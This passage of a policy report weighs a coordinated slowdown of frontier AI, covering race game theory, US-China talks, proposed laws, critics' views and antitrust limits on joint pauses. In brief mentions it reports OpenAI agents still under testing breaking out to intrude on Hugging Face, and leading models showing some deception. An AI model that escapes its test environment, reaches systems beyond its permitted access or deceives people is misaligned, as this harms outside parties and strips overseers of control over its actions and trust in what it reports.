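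A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both could gain. A leader and a laggard compete for a prize worth 1. If they race, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they avoid disaster, the laggard wins one time in five. The laggard's expected payoff from racing is therefore 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and the leader's is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56.

If the laggard stops, the leader can slow down, and the risk of disaster falls to 10 per cent. A laggard that receives a share *s* of the prize then expects 0.9*s*, and the leader expects 0.9(1 − *s*). Both do better than they would by racing if the share is between 16 and 38 per cent. The gain comes entirely from the lower risk of disaster, so a leader that doesn't believe in the danger would see no benefit in sharing the prize.

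A closer rival costs more. If each side had an even chance of winning, the laggard would want at least 39 per cent.

What the leader shares matters too, because the laggard could take the technology and race anyway. If sharing it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent, the laggard can expect 0.28 from breaking the agreement, and will keep it only for a share of at least 31 per cent. If its chance rises to 50 per cent, it will want 39 per cent, which is more than the leader would give. A leader can reduce this problem by sharing the products of AI, such as new medicines or access to a model on its own servers, and keeping back the means of building a rival system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, which entitles countries without nuclear weapons to the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology.

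Inducements suit a state or company that races because it fears being shut out. They are less likely to satisfy one that wants to dominate, and nobody can bargain with anonymous users of open-weight models. Inducements might also encourage people to start new projects if they expect someone to pay them to stop.

President Trump has ruled out the American side of such a bargain for now. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, but most available measurements suggest about half a year.

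### Reassuring a rival that expects the worst

Patell and Guest examine what a leading state could do if it doesn't want to share its technology or provoke an attack. They propose that the United States demonstrate "restraint", meaning a believable commitment never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. They do not use the word to mean slower development.

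A rival's fear of losing its independence depends on how likely it thinks three things are: that AI can bring decisive superiority, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival puts the first two at 50 per cent each, and the third at 40 per cent given the first two, it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing its independence. If American commitments cut the 40 per cent to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent. That might be enough to make a preventive war look worse than waiting, even though the rival still doesn't fully trust the United States.

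Patell and Guest describe several kinds of costly signal, which are actions that a state wouldn't find worth taking unless it intended to keep its word. For example, a government can "tie its hands" by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, because it would lose face at home and abroad if it broke the promise. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack on another country's independence very difficult or impossible. AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide their models' behaviour. More speculative measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

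Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. First, AI could change the balance of power so much that today's penalties become trivial. A government with aggressive aims could make every reassuring gesture until it had overwhelming power, then break its promises with little concern for its reputation. Second, intentions change. A rival may trust the present American government and still fear its successor, or fear what great power would do to the people who hold it.

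Patell and Guest conclude that a credible commitment would be difficult to make if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain decisive power. They think it is more feasible under realistic uncertainty, partly because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only for a while. They argue that the United States would be protecting itself, not making a concession to an adversary, because a war with a comparable power would do it extreme harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

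This approach could reassure a rival state that would rather not race but fears defeat. It does not reduce the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control. A government worried about that risk would still want the United States to slow down, even if Washington sincerely promised not to attack.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry announced both as part of an eight-point consensus. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the two sides to agree on the main dangers. His examples in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* were uncontrollable agents and attackers who don't work for any state. A holdout of that kind threatens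 both governments, so they are more likely to cooperate on it than on the race between them.

Bessent described broader aims in a November speech, quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

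These understandings don't limit what anyone may train, and important details of the incident channel are still missing. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The consultant Paul Triolo told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump had said after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

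Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

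- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The list includes no limit on capabilities and no penalty for a country that refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. But Burnham wants the compact signed at the November 2027 summit, and he has warned that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

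Burnham will also need the support of countries that have so far declined stronger proposals. In September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but the United States and China did not join them (The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026)). Britain has expertise to offer. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends.

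In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most forceful domestic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would outlaw developing or deploying superintelligence, and would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun to review models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

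The sponsors have had trouble defining what they want to ban. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say existing models can do. Their September press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

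Such a law could restrain every American developer, including one that had refused all voluntary agreements. To deal with foreign holdouts, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, but Trump could still veto the bill, and he told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, not restrain it.

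Amodei wants a law that stops short of a ban. Under the outline he published on 30 November, as summarised by Common Dreams (2026), the government could block models that failed independent safety tests, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that such short waits would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent.

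## The view that there is no willing majority, or that restraint does harm

Agreements, treaties and laws all need support from enough companies or governments, and some critics doubt that enough of them are willing. Others think restraint would mainly protect the companies that propose it, or that it would make the world more dangerous. Some of these critics fear AI greatly and others hardly at all.

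### Developers who would race anyway

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that the idea of a coordination problem "explains almost nothing about the challenge of the AI risk problem". He thought too many people in AI didn't want to slow down, whatever their rivals did. Some don't believe in the danger, and others may be willing to risk it. He imagined a developer who would happily take a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business ever.

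Game theorists call it deadlock when a party prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. Suppose a developer counts a catastrophe as −1 and values the extra gains from a race at 0.02. If it believes the race adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, it prefers mutual restraint by 0.08. If it believes the race adds only one point, it prefers racing by 0.01, even when certain that every rival would stop.

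Karnofsky argued against staying out of AI development because he thought an exodus of everyone who shared his fears would do more harm than good. He expected it to slow progress only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and many of the staff. If Anthropic dropped out, he expected its rivals to be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

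Some people think it is wrong to race at all, because each developer should act as it would want similar developers to act. Karnofsky accepts that principle for something like littering, but he thinks it fails for racing because his own decision to stop would be almost no evidence of whether the others would. He compared racing to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which he said isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

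His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the principle might have applied around 2019, when worried people ran the few leading companies. Karnofsky partly agreed, though he thought the slowdown would have been moderate even then. Wiblin also suggested that some leaders were privately more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky replied that he knew the field fairly well and would be embarrassed if everyone secretly thought this way. He would be especially surprised if it were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

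Karnofsky's conclusion suits Anthropic, where he works, and he told listeners he wasn't neutral. It also applies mainly to a company that stops alone. He said in the same interview that getting risk really low would require rules that everyone had to follow. His argument therefore counts against relying on goodwill and, if anything, strengthens the case for compulsory rules.

### What developers say they want

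Fourteen months later, one of Karnofsky's three examples had changed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Musk, Amodei and Altman had all said AI development needed to slow down. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown the same week. China's government has agreed to discuss AI risks, but that is little evidence of what Chinese developers want. Karnofsky's claim is weaker for the leading American companies than it was in 2025, but has hardly changed elsewhere.

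A developer's call for a slowdown is weaker evidence of its willingness to hold back the more readily an unwilling developer would make the same call. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer would hold back if its rivals did. Suppose also that a willing developer would have a 90 per cent chance of calling for a slowdown, and that an unwilling one would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so, to win goodwill or in the hope that its rivals would act on the call. After hearing the call, the observer should raise the estimate only to 44 per cent.

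A step that requires a sacrifice is more informative. If half of willing developers would take it and only 5 per cent of unwilling ones would, the observer's estimate should rise from 30 to 81 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic sacrificed little by endorsing the July statement, since it didn't commit them to slowing down. OpenAI probably sacrificed more by putting off its stock market listing while it worked on safety, a delay ABC News also reported. Whether the companies kept their promises is a better test of their willingness than anything they signed.

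The small share of ordinary staff who signed in July is also hard to interpret, because supporters may stay silent if they dislike petitions or worry about their jobs. The count is a minimum for support among the people who build these systems, and actual support could be several times higher.

### What citizens want

A majority of the American public does want AI to develop more slowly. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent in February. *The public wants a say in AI development*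 (Gold, 2026) reported a smaller share, half of voters, in a September poll.

Few of these people want AI development to stop. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow it down, but most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can slow down and stay ahead only if China also slows down or if the slowdown doesn't use up the whole American lead.

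In polls that make voters choose, most favor caution on AI. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. But "careful" is an easy word to agree with, and neither question tied the choice to a personal sacrifice.

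The majority in these polls is of citizens, not developers, and it can restrain developers only through a government. Americans disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The polls cover only the United States, so they can't show what the Chinese public would accept.

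Karnofsky would be wrong if companies with no reputation for caution accepted a verifiable offer of mutual restraint that required real sacrifices from them. If they refused, the deadlock would be hard to deny. Nobody has publicly made them such an offer, which is one reason the dispute continues.

### Would restraint serve the companies that propose it?

Other critics accept that Anthropic and OpenAI want new rules but suspect them of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and now the chair of his council of science advisers, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes that charge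 and a later one from August 2026, when Sacks attacked plans for a regulator that would test models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that models would wait in line and China would win.

His reply to Amodei's September essay was more unexpected. He wrote "Go ahead" in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow it down by slowing themselves down, without an antitrust exemption, an approval regime, or evaluators to police companies further behind. He added that caution would be good business, because both companies would face huge claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If they made regulation a condition of slowing down, he would conclude that they had wanted regulation all along.

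So Sacks objects to the conditions, not to the slowdown itself. Altman has conceded part of the point, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But the duopoly is less secure than Sacks suggests, because Google's best models score close to those of the two companies. If the two slowed down together, Google might soon overtake them.

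*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, also argues that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot, while liability grows with what a product does. The column points out that Amodei asked for audits and didn't mention product liability. It cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier.

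Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on the audit, while a company with $40 million would spend half. The usual reply is to exempt companies below a revenue threshold. If the threshold is $500 million, no company pays more than 4 per cent. But a company just above the threshold still pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion company does, so the exemption reduces the larger company's advantage without removing it.

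A revenue threshold has a worse defect for anyone who fears a weakest link, because it would exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. A capability threshold would cover that company but put the full cost of audits on a business that may be unable to pay. The Townhall column makes a similar complaint about rules based on model size, predicting that Anthropic will meet them and startups will not. Governments could pay for the audits or charge for them in proportion to revenue. Most startups build products on other companies' models and would stay below any threshold set near the frontier.

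Sacks also questions the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator. He calls it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". An evaluator's independence matters most if evaluators gain power over rivals' releases. The remedy would be to have several evaluators and let someone other than the developer choose among them.

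Proof of self-interest wouldn't settle the argument, since a rule can profit the company that proposes it and still make everybody safer. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit neatly with Bullock's complaint that Anthropic had lobbied for limits on the government's power to block models, because a company using regulation to keep out competitors would be expected to want more of it.

Sacks's own test was whether the companies would slow down without getting anything in return. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model counts in its favour, but six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company in the lead. Anthropic's support for a rule that burdened it more than its smaller rivals, such as strict liability for the harm its models do, would be much stronger evidence against the charge. If it opposed any exemption for small developers, that would support the charge.

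### Each company at its own pace

Zuckerberg shares Sacks's view that the market already rewards caution. In September he argued that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm they cause, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to make it safe. "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement, and that others could do the same.

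Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, went a little further. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him saying that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling", which means Meta might wait for safety work before building larger systems. Meta would then be holding out from an agreement without necessarily being reckless. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said more plainly that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

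The market argument works best for faults that customers can see and courts can trace. It works less well for an extinction, after which there would be nobody to sue, or for a disaster that does more damage than the company can pay for. A company worth $1.3 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 13 per cent of it, so the threat of liability would reflect only that share of the harm.

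OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents inside their test environment in July, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face. Sacks treats the episode as a lesson companies have now learned through the market. It could equally show that commercial incentives take effect only after a first accident, which would make them a poor safeguard against an accident that can happen only once. A long record of companies delaying dangerous models at their own expense, before anything went wrong, would be good evidence for Zuckerberg's view.

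The Trump administration rejects a slowdown mainly because it thinks China would gain an advantage. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and has preferred voluntary commitments from companies. A cautious majority of American developers therefore can't count on the government to restrain a holdout. The administration's position may not last, since 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of how Trump handles AI, according to the AP-NORC poll.

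### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI poses an emergency that developers need to coordinate against. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly while people stayed in control.

They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but organisations take years to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories gained little from them until owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

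Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, and such failures make buyers careful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from its use, which would make frontier development the wrong activity to slow down.

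They also doubt that countries have much reason to race at the expense of safety. They argue that careless use of AI, like careless use of nuclear power, causes accidents mostly in the country that allows it. Nuclear power stations didn't set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did, and fear of accidents turned many countries against nuclear power. This contradicts the weakest-link view's basic assumption that one careless developer can endanger everyone.

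Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research might find out. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone trusted it with anything important. Leading models have already shown some deception, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem, and AI can help to detect it.

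Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. For example, they would counter AI-written phishing emails by improving email filters and browser security instead of trying to build a model that refuses to write persuasive messages, since the model can't distinguish marketing from fraud. Such defences appeal to a cautious majority because they also work against a holdout's AI and need nobody's agreement. Believers in superintelligence disagree about how much they would help against a system much more capable than its defenders.

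### Who gains power when access narrows

Narayanan and Kapoor think some forms of restraint would make matters worse. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If enforcement succeeded, a few companies would supply everybody. A flaw in one model could then expose every product built on it, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to find such flaws.

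The two worry more about people using AI to dominate others than about AI itself, so they want power widely spread. Zuckerberg made a similar case in an August essay, although Meta has a commercial interest in that position. Scher and colleagues fear that a race without restraint could lead to the same concentration of power.

Restraint can protect established companies if it limits who may develop AI, for example through a licence that only they can get. Limiting how fast the leaders may advance has the opposite effect, because it lets others catch up. But someone has to enforce that limit, and an authority that can inspect every large data centre holds considerable power of its own.

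Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the same principle can protect people from risks that others impose on them. In the poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. They could reasonably reject a race that rests on the equally controversial belief that the risk is negligible.

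The events of 2026 undermined one of the essay's main premises, that a system does harm only after it has been trusted with important work and that the careless party bears the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI, so the harm came from development, before any customer had decided whether to trust them, and it fell on another company. In the essay's favor, the damage was far short of a catastrophe, and better security at the target is exactly what a resilience policy would recommend.

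The claim about slow adoption has held up better. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 48 per cent of voters said they used AI at least monthly, up six points from June, and the rest said they used it rarely or never. That growth is far from a sudden transformation, though the figure does not measure how intensively businesses use AI.

The evidence on nonproliferation is mixed. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only a short time, which supports the claim that capabilities spread. But few people can run the largest open-weight models, and export controls may be holding China back. Controls can apparently delay a rival even if they can't exclude it permanently.

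Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how quickly new applications are adopted. If organisations handed consequential decisions to AI within months, before regulators could respond, their main reason for expecting gradual change would no longer hold. A major disaster caused by a system still inside a developer would be stronger evidence against them, but it would come too late to be useful. They therefore ask governments to set up early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection now, and to be ready to change course. The worry about power would be much weaker if a country limited its leading developers and new companies still reached the frontier.

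## Whether companies may lawfully bind one another

Any developer may lawfully slow down on its own, as Sacks invited Anthropic and OpenAI to do. But conditional cooperation depends on developers promising to slow down if their rivals do, which raises a legal problem because cartels also rely on promises between competitors to hold back.

Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year from subscribers and spend $6 billion on new models, mostly to keep customers from switching to the other. If they agree to develop models half as fast, at half the cost, neither loses customers, and each company's profit rises from $4 billion to $7 billion. Subscribers pay the same price for older models. Even if the companies agreed only because they feared a catastrophe, their customers are no better off than if the companies had done it to raise profits.

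Subscribers took a similar complaint to court within a week of Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers sued the companies in California on 18 September and asked to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim the companies struck a deal when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed the essay on the day it appeared. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

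The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. US courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because rivals behave alike. The plaintiffs also point to the July statement, but its signatories were asking for government help. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. A cautious majority may therefore lobby for a rule that it could not lawfully impose itself.

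### How courts would judge three kinds of cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read as covering only unreasonable restraints. Judges are most suspicious of horizontal agreements, those between competitors at the same level of a market, such as two AI developers. An agreement between a developer and its chip supplier is normally not horizontal.

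Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The companies can answer that their agreement also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering their effects or the reasons for them. These include price fixing and "naked" limits on output, whose only purpose is to restrict production.

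A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with another company, or to make suppliers or customers refuse to deal with it. It is most likely to be illegal per se if the group has market power or controls something that the target needs in order to compete.

Sharing safety findings is the easiest case, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares such sharing with the exchange of technical information about cyberattacks, which US authorities said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer could tell its rivals how someone had tricked its model into helping with an attack. Telling them when it planned to release its next model or how much it was spending on training would be riskier. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. Felstead (2026),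 in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain that limit.

A joint pause is much harder to defend. Felstead explains in a second article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that a pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might call it an output restriction and condemn it per se.

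Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be allowed to argue that the pause made people safer. In 1978, an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. According to Holland & Knight, companies would have a stronger case if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

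Refusing to deal with a holdout carries the greatest risk, because it is a group boycott. A supplier may generally choose its own customers, but it may not join its competitors in a plan to exclude one. The majority might, for example, persuade chipmakers and cloud companies to cut off a developer that failed a safety test. In 1961, the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue over a similar arrangement, in which an industry association withheld its seal of approval from the burner and gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The manufacturer said that its competitors had influenced the tests. An AI developer cut off from chips could make the same accusation, and since it cannot compete without chips, a court might well apply the per se rule.

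Safe teams in Han's models could restrain unsafe ones by punishing them, for instance by refusing to share research with them. Real companies that agreed to punish another company this way could have to pay it damages.

Those damages can be large because successful plaintiffs receive three times their loss. If a slowdown cut the value of ten million $20-a-month subscriptions by a tenth for six months, customers would lose $120 million and could be awarded $360 million. A company worth a trillion dollars could afford that. But state attorneys general can sue too, and Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to deter companies even from cooperation that judges would eventually allow. People who take part in a cartel can also go to prison.

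### Four ways to pause together

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Under this plan, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. Other developers receive a warning, pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Work resumes after the developer has investigated the danger, added safeguards and met a safety threshold.

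Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not mention pausing because of a rival's model, which is the expensive part of the plan. They describe four versions:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | What happens to a developer that doesn't take part |
|---|---|---|
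| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | It may get bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement | The other signatories, through contractual penalties | It owes nothing and can carry on |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that all members hire | It has no contract with the auditor and can carry on |
| Legal duty | A regulator that can investigate and fine | It breaks the law if it is within the regulator's reach |

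Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results and outsiders press them to pause if the results are alarming. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this, because each company decides for itself. Alaga and Schuett like it least of the four options, because a single developer that ignored the pressure might cause severe harm.

A pausing agreement adds a contract, an independent arbitrator and penalties. A signatory could still break the agreement and pay the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest setting penalties high and tying them to revenue. An outsider would pay nothing and could catch up with the signatories or extend its lead while they paused. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, could make pausing a condition of membership, but a company that refused would lose only the benefits of membership.

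Alaga and Schuett consider a mutual auditor especially promising. Each developer would sign its own contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests, order pauses and decide when work may resume. This would make it harder for members to cheat, but the auditor would have no power over developers that hadn't signed. Developers might refuse to sign unless their main competitors did, so one major developer's refusal could keep others from joining.

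The auditor was also meant to reduce the antitrust problem, since each developer would contract with the auditor rather than with the other developers. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust lawyers, supposed that these separate contracts would be lawful. Felstead considers this arrangement easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

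In 2000, a US appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer Toys "R" Us had used separate contracts with toy makers to organise a boycott of warehouse clubs. Each toy maker had agreed to limit its sales to the clubs if the others did. A developer in a stag hunt needs the same assurance that others will cooperate. Felstead points out that the commitments, warnings, inspections and penalties that make a pause reliable would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

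Developers could also use a joint pause to gain a competitive advantage. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to slow its competitors, and that a lagging one might want a pause to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers.

A legal duty solves more of these problems than the other three versions. A developer that refused to pause would face a regulator that could investigate and fine it, and companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. Alaga and Schuett want such a law eventually, though they warn that legislation takes time and that companies may lobby to weaken it.

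### Do the companies need an exemption?

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* describes a request from Anthropic for a more limited waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver.

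Current and former officials are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), repeated the charge of regulatory capture when he said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

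Kanter and Felstead disagree less than their remarks suggest. Kanter was talking about legitimate collaboration on safety and security, while Felstead is mainly worried about a joint pause. They can both be right if companies may freely exchange warnings but may not agree to pause. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. That helps developers who want to learn from one another, but it doesn't establish that they may slow down together.

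A panel of antitrust experts addressed the slowdown itself in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Some thought the rule of reason could already separate honest safety cooperation from collusion. One replied that weighing safety against competition is outside the authorities' remit and expertise, and that the engineers' case arguably forbids it. Another thought developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation to any private arrangement.

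The main question is how a court would apply the engineers' case. If a court followed it strictly, even sincere and well-designed restraint could be illegal, and guidance from the authorities would not change the law. If a court distinguished that case's bidding ban from a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, companies might need only narrow terms and good records to stay within the law. No court has yet decided the question for AI.

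### What the authorities could offer

Guidance from the antitrust authorities would be the quickest remedy. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, withdrew them in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026. New guidelines could explain when the authorities would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intended to challenge it.

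Stanley Woodward, who was running the department's antitrust division in September, said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was then considering guidance on AI safety, but it does not appear to have published any by early December. Guidance would not bind judges or private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the September lawsuit, which subscribers filed.

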